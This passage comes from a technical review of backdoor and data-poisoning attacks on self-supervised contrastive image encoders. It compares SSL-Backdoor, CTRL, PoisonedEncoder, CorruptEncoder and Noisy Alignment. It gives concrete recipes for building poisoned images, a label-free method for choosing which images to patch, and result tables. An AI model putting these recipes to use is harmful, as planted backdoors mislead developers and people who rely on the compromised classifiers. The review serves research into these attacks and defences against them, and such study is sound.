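The first term matches object with object, and the second matches trigger with trigger. The third matches object with trigger, which adds a step missing from the shared-context explanation: training can make the views more similar by moving the representations of the object and the trigger closer together, even when each view contains both.

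The same model can also account for the control if we assume that training adjusts $\alpha$. Suppose the object parts of two views have a similarity of 0.6, the patch parts match perfectly, and object and patch are still unrelated. If the encoder ignores the patch, the similarity of the views is 0.6. If it gives the patch a weight of 0.3 and the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.66 when both views show the patch and falls to 0.55 when only one does. Training therefore favors representing the patch in the ordinary attack and ignoring it in the control.

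| What the two views show | Weight on object–patch similarity | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Object and patch in both | $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, at most one half | Represents the patch and moves it towards the object |
| Object in one, object and patch in the other | $\alpha$ | Reduces $\alpha$, so the patch loses its influence |
| Object in one, only the patch in the other | 1 | Has to move patch and object together |

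This reconciliation is an inference from the published results and a simplified formula. Li and colleagues note that the mixture assumption holds only approximately. If the reconciliation is right, Saha and colleagues explain SSL-Backdoor correctly, and Zhang and colleagues explain why separating the object from the patch can strengthen the attack. A direct test would show the patch in only one view and vary how much of the target object appears with it. The attack should get stronger as less of the object appears in the patched view.

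### Where patched images end up in feature space

In their review, Kuniyilh and Machacy describe contrastive backdoors as attacks on the geometry of the feature space rather than on final predictions. Saha and colleagues are among several teams that have measured or plotted that geometry. They plotted 500 clean test images from ten categories and 50 patched images using t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to two dimensions. The patched images were scattered across the plot with clean encoders but lay close to the target category with backdoored ones. However, distances in such plots are unreliable, and both explanations predict this pattern.

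Two studies measured how close poisoned images are to the target category in feature space. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) takes the similarity between the average vector of images with the trigger and that of the target category, and divides it by the average similarity among all categories. In their study of defences, Li and colleagues used an "entanglement ratio". For each of 1,000 clean images of the target category, they found the nearest neighbors in a pool of 800 poisoned images plus 800 clean images from each category, and counted how many were poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbors were poisoned, and a similar share were clean images of the target category. When training used labels, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbors than images of an unrelated category.

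A classifier trained with labels can give the trigger and the target category the same label even if their features are separate. A contrastive encoder has no label to connect them, so the attack works only if their features overlap.

The overlap develops in the later layers of the network. Li and colleagues truncated a backdoored encoder at different layers and trained a classifier on the features from each truncated version. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% after an early block of layers to 83.1% with the full network, while the ASR rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. Early layers are usually good at detecting simple patterns, so the low ASR there suggests that the attack needs developed category features as well as a trigger detector. This experiment used the frequency trigger, and a patch might behave differently.

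Changing the trigger's strength gives better evidence about the mechanism. As Li and colleagues increased the size of the frequency change, the ASR of contrastive attacks rose to about 100% and then collapsed, while the ASR of the attack on labeled training rose and stayed high. Contrastive attacks worked best when the vectors of poisoned images still carried some information about the original object. A very strong trigger obscures the dog, leaving the encoder with little to connect the trigger to. The ASR of patch attacks similarly rises and then falls as the patch gets larger.

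The CTRL paper derives this pattern from the mixture model. Under its assumptions, the average similarity between a triggered image from another category and a clean target image is at least:

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small non-negative number. If it is 0.1, the bound is 0.23 for a trigger weight of 0.3, 0.53 for a weight of 0.7, and −0.05 for a weight of 0.95. The group's measurements on CIFAR-10 also rose and then fell, although a lower bound alone does not show that the real similarity falls. The results count against a strong reading of the shared-context argument, in which the encoder only needs to detect the patch very well, rather than having to learn both the patch and the category from the same images.

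The link can also weaken as training continues. Chen and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder during pretraining on ImageNet-100 and found that its attack success rate reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often declined. They suspect that later training weakens the link between patch and object by spreading vectors more evenly through the feature space. This explanation fits MoCo v2, which uses negatives to push the vectors of different images apart, better than it fits BYOL, which has no negatives but showed the same early peak.

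### Methods that do not pull views together

Both explanations depend on the encoder being trained to match two views of an image, so the attack should be weak against methods that train it differently. Saha and colleagues predicted this for Jigsaw and RotNet, and the attack barely worked on either, but both methods produced encoders too weak for the result to be much evidence.

RotNet's backdoored encoders did react to the patch. With 10% of the labels, they lowered accuracy on patched images by 8 points, although they did not increase predictions of the target on average. They probably learned to detect the patch because it turns with the picture, so its orientation reveals the rotation that the encoder has to detect. The patch appears only on the target category in the training data, yet the encoders linked the two faintly at best. With 1% of the labels, the largest rise in false positives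 was from 50 to 154, with laptop as the target. Learning to detect a patch that accompanies one category does not seem to be enough for an effective attack, although RotNet's weak category features could also explain the failure.

The masked autoencoder, which had an ASR of 1.7%, is a better test, but two other differences from the MoCo v2 runs could explain the low ASR. The network was a ViT-B instead of a ResNet-18, and Saha and colleagues retrained all of it on the labeled images.

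The choice of network probably does not explain the low ASR, since Tejankar and colleagues reached 34.5% against a ViT-B that did learn by matching views. Retraining is harder to rule out. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues found that retraining the whole model instead of training only the classifier, using SimCLR and CIFAR-10, lowered the ASR from 67.3% to 65.1% with a weak trigger and from 86.3% to 71.7% with a stronger one. A similar drop would not reduce a strong attack to 1.7%, but CTRL uses a frequency trigger and the labeled data were different, so a patch backdoor might be more fragile.

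The attack still had some effect on the masked autoencoder. With gas mask as the target, false positives rose from 52 for the clean encoder to 291 for the poisoned one, and with ambulance they rose from 29 to 180. To fill in hidden parts of an image, an encoder must also learn what appears together, which may be enough to link the patch weakly to the category. Pulling together views of the same image seems to make the attack much stronger, but these experiments do not show that it is necessary.

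## Whether the poisoned images must share a category

Saha and colleagues tested whether SSL-Backdoor works as well when the patch is pasted on images of any category, which would spare an attacker the search for images of the target category. They pasted one patch on 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, drawn at random from all categories, and pretrained MoCo v2 on the resulting dataset. This poisoned about 6,500 images, ten times the usual number. Across five of their ten patches, average accuracy on patched images fell from 46.6% with the clean encoder to 41.7% with the poisoned one.

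Saha and colleagues describe this loss as much lower than in the targeted attack, but their figures for the standard attack, with about 650 poisoned images, do not support that. The table compares the two attacks using the same five patches, each labeled with the category it was paired with in the main experiments.

| Patch | Points of patched accuracy lost, random categories | Points lost, one category |
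|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler's | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| Ambulance's | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Laptop's | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Pirate ship's | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Vacuum cleaner's | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| **Average** | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The two attacks did almost the same damage on average, but the random attack needed ten times as many images. The paper's description does hold for the stronger version of the targeted attack, in which every image of one category (about 1,300) carried the patch and patched accuracy fell to 31.8%. A single patch caused almost two thirds of the random attack's total loss, and the other four caused an average loss of 2.2 points.

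Saha and colleagues expected that no category would dominate the wrong predictions, but they did not publish counts by category. Wang and colleagues measured the distribution in a baseline that patched a randomly selected 0.6% of the images. The most common wrong category accounted for 1.2% of predictions on patched images from other categories with SimCLR and 0.9% with MoCo v2, close to an even spread over 100 categories. With BYOL the figure was 6.5%, so random patching can sometimes mildly favor one category.

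Another way to attack many categories is to give each its own patch. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, did this with visible 50-by-50-pixel patches against networks that group images without labels. Adding the wrong category's patch to test images lowered grouping accuracy from 88.4% to 73.3%. When only one category had carried a patch in training, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.5%. But a different patch on one category lowered it to 73.2%, so it is unclear whether attacking every category does more damage. Each patch still belonged to a single category, so these experiments do not show that one patch can work across unrelated images.

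### Finding one category without labels

The attacker therefore needs images from the same category, but may not have labels for them. Wang and colleagues imagine someone who offers unofficial downloads of a dataset such as CEM500K, which contains 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. This person has every image and can alter some before passing the set on, but lacks the expertise to label the images. Such an attacker has more access than the attacker in SSL-Backdoor.

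The attacker trains a clean encoder on the images, or downloads one, and then looks for a group of images with similar feature vectors. Wang and colleagues judge each group by its class consistency, the share of its images that belong to its most common category. On CIFAR-10, a random selection has a class consistency of about 10%, while a group containing only trucks has 100%. The attacker cannot calculate class consistency, because it depends on labels the attacker does not have.

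The simpler method uses K-means, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its members. The attacker takes the smallest cluster with enough images and patches a random sample from it. Small clusters are better because large ones tend to mix categories. On CIFAR-10, the clusters ranged from 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, although the categories are equal in size.

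The clustering result depends on where the cluster centers start. On CIFAR-10, one good run gave a class consistency of 86.9%, a bad one gave 45.5%, and some gave only about 20%. Without labels, the attacker can't easily tell a good run from a bad one. Not knowing the number of categories is less of a problem. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and although 11 clusters scored best on a standard measure of cluster quality, class consistency was about the same with 10.

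### Selection by contrastive similarity

To avoid this dependence on luck, Wang and colleagues score every image in the dataset:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^{+} \in P_x} f(x)\cdot f(x^{+}) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

- $x$ is the image being scored, and $f(x)$ is its feature vector from the clean encoder.
- $P_x$ contains the $M$ images most similar to $x$, where $M$ is the number of images the attacker wants to patch. The published algorithm counts $x$ itself as one of them.
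- $N_x$ contains the next $M$ most similar images.

The attacker patches the $M$ images in $P_x$ for the image $x$ with the highest score. An image scores high when the images closest to it are very similar to it and the next closest are much less similar.

Suppose five images, A to E, each have a two-number vector, and the attacker wants to patch two of them. A and B might show lobsters, while C, D and E show dogs of three different breeds.

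| Image | Vector | Two most similar, including itself | Next two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 + 0.96 | 0.28 + 0 | 1.68 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 + 0.96 | 0.54 + 0.28 | 1.14 |
| C | (0.28, 0.96) | 1 + 0.96 | 0.84 + 0.54 | 0.58 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 + 0.96 | 0.96 + 0.28 | 0.72 |
| E | (−0.28, 0.96) | 1 + 0.96 | 0.84 + 0 | 1.12 |

Each image has an equally close companion, so the positive sum is the same for all of them. The subtracted sum favors A, so the attacker patches A and B. Choosing C and its companion instead would have mixed two breeds.

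Both parts of the score were necessary on ImageNet-100. With SimCLR, the positive sum alone gave a class consistency of 38.8% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8%, while the subtracted sum alone gave 44.4% and 3.3%. Together they gave 99.7% and 74.5%. On CIFAR-10, the positive sum alone gave a strong attack, with an ASR of 82.5%, compared with 88.2% for the full score.

The method always selects the same images for a given encoder, but changing the encoder can change the selection considerably. On CIFAR-10, class consistency was 95.4% with vectors from MoCo v2 but 65.4% with vectors from Barlow Twins, a method that matches two views without using negatives.

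### Results on ImageNet-100

Wang and colleagues pasted a fixed, visible patch at a random position on 0.6% of the ImageNet-100 pretraining images. The patch was one sixth as wide and as tall as the image. They patched nearly 700 images, which is about 60% of a category if all of them come from the same one. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each method of selecting the images to patch.

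| Pretraining method | Random | Clustering | Contrastive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| BYOL | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| **Class consistency of the patched images** | 1.7% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the random baseline. The gap between clustering and contrastive selection is surprisingly large given that their class consistencies differ by only about five points. With Barlow Twins, the attack success rate rose from 19.8% to 73.9%.

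Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has labels. For SimCLR, they took the category that each method had found and used the true labels to patch only images from that category. The ASR was 75.0% for the category found by contrastive selection, almost the same as without labels, and 53.5% for the one found by clustering, up from 40.3% without labels. Even with perfect labels, then, the two categories differed by 21.5 points, which is most of the 34-point gap between the methods without labels. Contrastive selection picks out a group that stands apart from other images, which may also make it an easier target. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only one category per method.

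On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection comes within one point of the attack success rate (ASR) achieved with labels, as Wang and colleagues report. Their claim does not hold on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 88.2% without labels and 95.3% with them.

These success rates also mean something different from those for SSL-Backdoor, whose attacker chooses the target category in advance. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the rate for every category after testing and reported the highest. Except with random selection, the category with the highest rate was always the most common one among the patched training images. An attacker who can recognize what those images show could therefore predict the target before pretraining, but could not use the method to target a specific category of their choice, such as Rottweilers.

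### The mutual-information argument

Wang and colleagues use mutual information to explain why class consistency matters. Let $X$ be an image, $Z$ its representation, and $S$ a variable that is 1 if the attacker patches the image and 0 otherwise. They assume that pretraining makes $Z$ as informative as possible about $X$, and that the encoder learns features more easily when they depend strongly on this objective. The attacker should therefore choose the patched images so that $S$ shares as much information as possible with $X$ and $Z$ together.

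When labels are available, the category takes the place of $Z$. On ImageNet-100 with 0.6% of images patched, the uncertainty about whether an image has the patch is about 0.053 bits. Knowing the image's category removes about 0.043 of those bits if all the patched images come from one category and make up 60% of it, but none if the attacker spreads the patch evenly over all categories.

To do without labels, Wang and colleagues assume that a well-trained encoder keeps nearly all the information in the image. The quantity to maximize then becomes:

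$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

Here $I(X;S)$ is the mutual information between the image and its patch status, $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about which image one has, and $H(X \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning whether it is patched. They interpret this as favoring splits where the images on each side are alike.

But this formula does not favor such splits. In their definition, the image completely determines whether the attacker patches it, so $I(X;S)$ equals $H(S)$, which depends only on the number of patched images. In the five-image example, patching any two gives 0.97 bits, whether they are two lobsters or a lobster and a dog. Similarity enters the argument only when Wang and colleagues replace the mutual information, which they cannot compute, with an estimate based on feature vectors. The success of their score is therefore evidence for choosing similar images,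 but little evidence for the principle they derived it from.

The assumption about the encoder is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues support it by citing *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2020). But that paper describes contrastive learning as maximizing the information a representation shares with the other view, which does not require the encoder to keep everything in the image.

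Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that high mutual information does not guarantee useful features either. They trained invertible networks, which cannot lose information, on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits. The mutual information between the two representations stayed constant, yet a linear classifier using them became more accurate during training. When they trained a network of the same design to produce poor features, the classifier did worse than on raw pixels.

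A simpler explanation, which follows from the mixture formula for poisoned views, also fits the results. If the objects that appear with the patch are all lobsters, they pull its representation in similar directions, but if they come from a hundred categories, the pulls largely cancel. If this is right, the poisoned images only need to have similar representations, and sharing a label is a reliable way to ensure that. This would also explain why a patch spread over ten kinds of cat still drew predictions towards cats.

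It is less clear how much mixing the attack can tolerate. With the incomplete versions of the score, the attack has almost no effect on ImageNet-100 when class consistency is around 40%. The unrelated images may have interfered, or the attacker may have had too few images of the main category, since 44% of the patched set is only about 300 images. Patching only those 300 would distinguish between the two explanations.

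The attack can fail even when all the poisoned images share a category. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-tested SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the target and a 1% poisoning rate. The ASR ranged from about 13% with MoCo v2 to 39% with BYOL, compared with about 10% by chance. On ImageNet-100, it stayed near chance with all four pretraining methods they tried. Wang and colleagues had an ASR of at least 95% with SimCLR when they had labels for CIFAR-10, but they patched about 60% of the category, compared with only a tenth of the trucks at a 1% poisoning rate.

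## Placing target objects and the patch on unrelated backgrounds

With SSL-Backdoor, the attacker needs hundreds of photographs of the target category and has little control over what appears next to the patch. Two attacks from 2022 instead use images that the attacker assembles from several parts. PoisonedEncoder joins two whole pictures, while CorruptEncoder puts a cut-out object and a patch on an unrelated background. Both attacks depend on random cropping to put a different part of the image in each view.

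### Joining two pictures

PoisonedEncoder did not originally use a patch. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, describe an attacker who wants later classifiers to mislabel one particular picture, such as a photograph of a stop sign that should come out as "speed limit". The attacker also holds some reference images, which are pictures of the target category. For a single chosen picture, the attacker's problem is:

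$$\max_{X_p}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\cos\big(f_{\theta^*}(t),\,f_{\theta^*}(r)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(X_c\cup X_p;\,\theta)$$

- $t$ is the chosen picture, and $R$ is the set of reference images.
- $X_p$ is the set of poisoned images, and $X_c$ is the rest of the pretraining set.
- $L$ is the contrastive loss, and $\theta^*$ stands for the encoder weights that training produces from all these images.
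- $f_{\theta^*}$ is the resulting encoder, and $\cos$ is the similarity between two of its feature vectors.

The attacker can't directly optimize the choice of poisoned images. Testing a single set would require pretraining an encoder on it, and the attacker knows neither the clean images nor the loss.

As a shortcut, Liu and colleagues join the chosen picture and a reference image, side by side or one above the other, and shrink the result to the normal image size. Whenever one random crop lands on the chosen picture and the other on the reference image, the developer's training lowers the contrastive loss and also raises the similarity in the formula, as the attacker intends.

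In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added 500 joined pictures to CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1%, and pretrained with SimCLR. The attacker had 50 reference images. The classifier's task was to sort pictures from STL10 into ten categories of animals and vehicles. The table compares PoisonedEncoder with two attacks that the researchers adapted from other kinds of training.

| Attack | Average similarity of chosen picture and reference images | Successes in ten trials |
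|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | not reported |
| Witches' Brew (small optimized pixel changes) | 0.26 | 1 |
| Interpolation (blends of the two pictures) | 0.46 | 5 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 0.69 | 8 |

The comparison with blending is the most interesting because that attack used the same chosen picture and reference images. Most crops of a blend show some of both pictures, but many crops of a joined picture show only one. Three extra successes in ten trials would be weak evidence alone, but the similarities support the same conclusion. Both results fit the idea that separating the two parts forces the encoder to relate them.

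Varying the arrangement also made the attack succeed more often. With the chosen picture always in the same position relative to the reference image, the attack succeeded in four to six of ten trials. With a mix of all four arrangements (left, right, above and below), it succeeded in eight. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small pictures, it succeeded in two to four trials with a fixed arrangement and seven with the mix. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied poisoned images.

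Later papers mostly treat PoisonedEncoder as a patch attack, a version that Liu and colleagues had already tested. They pasted a 10-by-10-pixel patch on pictures from other categories and joined each one to one of 50 pictures of airplanes. When such images made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 pretraining data, the STL10 classifier labeled an average of 96.5% of patched test pictures "airplane" over ten runs. The patch was large, covering about a tenth of a 32-by-32 image, and Liu and colleagues tested this version on only one pretraining set. It was unclear whether joined pictures would work as well on larger images or with far fewer reference images.

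### Cutting out the object

CorruptEncoder replaces the whole reference image with a reference object, which the attacker cuts out of it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CorruptEncoder*, outlined the objects by hand. Their attacker has three reference objects and makes each poisoned image in four steps:

1. Pick one of the three objects and a background at random. The backgrounds come from Places365, a large collection of photographs of scenes.
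2. Scale or crop the background until it is about twice as wide as the object and equally tall, or twice as tall and equally wide.
3. Put the object at one end of the background.
4. Paste a 40-by-40-pixel patch of random colors near the middle of the empty part, so that it does not touch the object.

The attacker repeats this 650 times and varies which side the object is on. Each object therefore appears in more than 200 poisoned images, usually against a different background.

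Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the design. It needs very few pictures of the target category, since the number of poisoned images no longer depends on how many such pictures the attacker can find. It also keeps the objects' original backgrounds out of the poisoned images, so the encoder can't link the patch to a lawn or a wall. Finally, the attacker builds every picture and can therefore choose a layout in which random crops often show the object in one view and the patch in the other. The proportions in step 2 come from calculating the probability of this.

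The second reason matters most when the attacker has few reference images. In SSL-Backdoor, the patch appears on hundreds of photographs with different backdrops, so no single backdrop recurs often enough to stand out. If the attacker instead made 650 poisoned images from three whole photographs, the same stretch of grass would appear more than 200 times, and many crops would contain grass but no dog. Training would then pull the patch's representation towards that of grass. A cut-out object still has some scenery around its outline, but the scenery changes from one poisoned image to the next while the object stays the same.

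### Results on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 random ImageNet categories (ImageNet100-A). They then built linear classifiers for four tasks. One used the same 100 categories, another used 100 different ones (ImageNet100-B), and the other two used Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Flowers (102 kinds of flower). Each task had one target category, such as the Havanese, a small dog, for Pets. Each attack used 650 poisoned images, and the table gives the average ASR over three trials.

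| Attack | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet100-B | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

CorruptEncoder had the highest attack success rate on every task, about 20 to 45 points above PoisonedEncoder. PoisonedEncoder's rate was much higher than those of the two attacks that only alter photographs of the target category. This ranking supports the idea that composed images link the patch to the category more strongly, at least with MoCo v2.

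The sizes of the gaps are less certain, because the conditions differed from those in the earlier papers. Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder with the same three reference photographs as CorruptEncoder, although Liu and colleagues had used 50 and found that its success rose with the number of reference images before leveling off. They tested SSL-Backdoor with CorruptEncoder's 40-pixel patch, which has 64% of the area of the usual 50-pixel one. They did use 650 pictures of the target category for each SSL-Backdoor task, but had to include duplicates where the smaller datasets had too few. The 1% on Flowers may partly reflect this repetition.

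The comparison also favored CorruptEncoder because Zhang and colleagues took the reference objects from the test set of the dataset on which they built the classifier. The objects were not among the classifier's training images, but they probably resembled those images more closely than pictures that a real attacker found elsewhere would.

Clean accuracy hardly changed:

| Encoder | Flowers | Pets | ImageNet100-B | ImageNet100-A |
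|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.8% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| Attacked with CorruptEncoder | 69.7% | 56.9% | 61.2% | 69.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder also learns something useful from the poisoned images, since they consist largely of ordinary photographs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

### Reference objects against whole reference images

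To see how much the cutting-out contributes, Zhang and colleagues compared reference objects with whole reference images for four target categories from ImageNet100-B.

| Target category | ASR with whole images | ASR with cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 7.3% | 90.6% |
| Ski mask | 37.6% | 84.3% |
| African hunting dog | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Shih-Tzu | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| **Average** | 42.7% | 87.9% |

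Cut-out objects gave similar results for all four categories, while whole images ranged from near failure to a strong attack. This fits the argument about backdrops. If a dog fills the frame, most crops contain some of it, so leaving the backdrop in does little to weaken the attack. If the dog is small, many crops pair the patch with something else. With only three photographs per category, the result would depend heavily on which three the attacker had.

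This experiment apparently shares encoders with the comparison between attacks, because its whole-image figures for the hunting dog, the ski mask and the Rottweiler are identical to the paper's figures for PoisonedEncoder. The two sets of results should therefore count as evidence only once. Zhang and colleagues do not say what kind of picture carried the patch in their version of PoisonedEncoder. If it was not a Places365 scene, that could explain part of the difference.

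### Other methods and pretraining sets

Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder also had a high ASR with SimCLR, MSF and SwAV, a method that trains an encoder to assign two views of an image to the same cluster. It worked with several network architectures too.

They also changed the pretraining set but kept ImageNet100-B as the classifier's task. The table shows the ASR, with the backdoored encoder's clean accuracy in parentheses.

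| Pretraining set | MoCo v2 | MSF |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of 100 ImageNet categories | 96.9% (52.1%) | 91.0% (54.1%) |
| MSCOCO, everyday scenes with several objects | 93.4% (56.9%) | 93.5% (58.0%) |
| SUN397, photographs of places | 93.2% (48.4%) | 99.8% (49.6%) |

The attack does not seem to need a pretraining set in which each picture shows one central object. SUN397 is a particularly useful test because an encoder trained on pictures of places is unlikely to learn much about dogs. The classifier built on that encoder was the least accurate of the three, yet the attack worked about as well as on the other two. Better features had seemed to strengthen SSL-Backdoor, but there is no sign of that here, possibly because the poisoned images themselves supply several hundred copies of the three objects that the encoder has to link to the patch.

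On the full ImageNet, the ASR was lower, at 74.9%, and clean accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 75.5% without the attack. The poisoning rate was still 0.5%, or about 6,500 composed images. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the drop. Unlike the other pretraining sets for this task, the full ImageNet contains clean photographs of the target category. These may have weakened the link between the patch and the target by letting the encoder learn what hunting dogs look like from them rather than from the poisoned images, although the ASR was 96.2% on ImageNet100-A, which also contained clean pictures of the target. Repetition may also have mattered, since each of three objects would have appeared more than 2,000 times.

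One poisoned encoder can affect several classifiers. Zhang and colleagues drew three different sets of ImageNet categories that all included the hunting dog, and in each set the patch caused roughly 90% of test pictures to be classified as that dog. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which other categories the classifier will have. The attack also worked when several target categories each had their own patch in a single pretraining run.

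### When the classifier misreads the reference object

CorruptEncoder ties the patch to three objects and relies on the classifier to recognize them. If the classifier mistakes the attacker's three Havanese for another small white breed, it will probably label patched images as that breed too. Zhang and colleagues name this as the attack's main weakness and expect it to be worst when the reference objects mostly have features that several categories share.

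The attack can also make the problem worse. Training makes the vectors of the object and the patch more similar, and the loss allows both to change. The object's vector may therefore shift towards the patch's vector and away from those of other pictures in its category.

PoisonedEncoder has the same weakness, which Liu and colleagues had already measured. On STL10, their attack succeeded in every trial for most target categories, but in only one of nine for dogs and five of nine for monkeys. The classifier also recognized these two categories least well, with accuracies of 49.5% and 54.2%, compared with an average of 71.5% for the rest. The results in *CorruptEncoder* may follow the same pattern, since Pets had both the lowest clean accuracy of the four tasks and the lowest ASR, but this could be a coincidence because each task had only one target category.

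This problem should affect SSL-Backdoor less, because its patch appears on hundreds of different photographs and a few unusual ones make little difference. CorruptEncoder needs only three pictures, but it lacks that protection as a result.

### CorruptEncoder+

CorruptEncoder+ adds a second kind of poisoned image to keep the reference objects close to the rest of their category. Zhang and colleagues write its aim as:

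$$\max_{\theta}\ \big[\,\mathrm{sim}(f_{obj}, f_{trig};\theta) + \lambda\cdot \mathrm{sim}(f_{obj}, f_{cls};\theta)\,\big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the encoder.
- $f_{obj}$ and $f_{trig}$ are the feature vectors of the reference object and the patch.
- $f_{cls}$ is the center of the target category, around which the vectors of its pictures cluster.
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between two vectors.
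- $\lambda$ sets how much the second similarity counts relative to the first.

The attacker has no access to the weights, so they again rely on the developer's training to maximize the objective. The ordinary composed images are used for the first term. For the second, the attacker joins a reference image to another picture of the target category, called a support reference image. When one view shows the first picture and the other view shows the second, the encoder learns to give them similar vectors. The attacker sets $\lambda$ through the mix of poisoned images, of which these joined images make up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 1/4$, this is one fifth, or 130 of the 650.

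A small example shows why the first term is not enough. If all vectors have length 1, similarity depends only on the angle between them. Suppose the patch is 20 degrees from the object (a similarity of 0.94) and the object is 60 degrees from the center of its category (0.5). The patch may then be anywhere from 40 to 80 degrees from the center, so its similarity to the center could be as low as 0.17. If the support images bring the object to within 30 degrees of the center, the patch is at most 50 degrees away, and its similarity is at least 0.64. The patch is still 20 degrees from the object, but it is now much more likely to fall on the target category's side of the classifier's boundary.

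On Pets, five support reference images raised the ASR from 72.1% to 93.6% without increasing the total number of poisoned images. One raised it to 79.7%, and ten raised it to 97.9%. On ImageNet100-B, the ASR rose from the original attack's 89.9% to 97.8%.

The mix mattered less than the number of extra pictures. With five support reference images on Pets, the results were:

| Support images among the 650 | $\lambda$ | ASR |
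|---|---|---|
| 0 (CorruptEncoder) | 0 | 72.1% |
| 130 | 1/4 | 93.6% |
| 260 | 2/3 | 94.3% |
| 390 | 3/2 | 88.4% |

In the last row, only 260 poisoned images still contained the patch, 60% fewer than in the original attack, yet the attack was stronger. This suggests that on Pets the link between patch and object was already good, and that the link between object and category was what limited the original attack.

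CorruptEncoder+ used eight pictures of the target category in this test and the original attack used three, so the gain does not show that the attacker needs a separate kind of poisoned image. Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet100-B that additional reference objects also raise the ASR of the original attack, because the classifier is then more likely to recognize at least some of them. Giving CorruptEncoder all eight pictures as reference objects would have been a fairer comparison on Pets. Joining whole pictures does save the attacker the work of cutting out the extra animals.

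Other teams have had much less success with these attacks. In a 2025 re-run on ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 55.1% for CorruptEncoder+ with MoCo v2 and 20.4% with BYOL. Dai and colleagues later found that both PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

### The same two links with captions

Zhang and colleagues also adapted CorruptEncoder to models that learn from pictures with captions, and the results show more clearly that a second link is needed. An earlier attack on such models, by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, pastes a patch on pictures and gives them captions that name the target category, so the model learns to link the patch to the name. This helps the attacker only if the model has also learned to link the name to pictures of the category.

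CorruptEncoder uses half of its poisoned pairs for that second link. These pairs show a reference object on a background, without the patch, and have a caption naming the category. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks with 500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, using ImageNet100-B as the classifier's task.

| Target category | Carlini and Terzis | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94.0% | 97.7% |
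| Ski mask | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 0.1% | 89.0% |

The older attack worked on street signs and ski masks but failed completely on the two dogs and the parrot. Zhang and colleagues explain that the pretraining set contained few captioned pictures of these animals, so the model linked the patch to a word it could not connect to any picture. The added pairs provided that connection, even though including them halved the number of pairs with the patch.

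## Joining target images to patched images of other things

At test time the attacker puts the patch on pictures of other things, such as pandas, and the encoder's features for the panda compete with those for the patch. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks teach the encoder to link the patch to the target category, but not to ignore whatever else the picture shows. In their example, a patched picture of a panda gets a probability of 54% for "panda" and 32% for "dog", the attacker's target, so the patch has some effect but the attack fails.

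Noisy Alignment, which Chen and colleagues released in August 2025, therefore joins a picture of the target category to a patched picture of something else. They use "noise" to mean the panda and anything else in the patched picture that could interfere with the encoder's response to the patch.

### Splitting the feature vector

The argument starts from two feature vectors. One belongs to a reference image and the other to a patched panda. The panda's vector splits into a part along the reference vector and a part at right angles to it:

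$$v = \alpha u + v_{\perp}, \qquad \alpha = v\cdot u$$

- $u$ is the vector of the reference image, scaled to length 1.
- $v$ is the vector of the patched panda.
- $\alpha$ measures how far $v$ extends in the direction of $u$.
- $v_{\perp}$ is the remainder, which is orthogonal to $u$. Features that belong only to the panda end up here.

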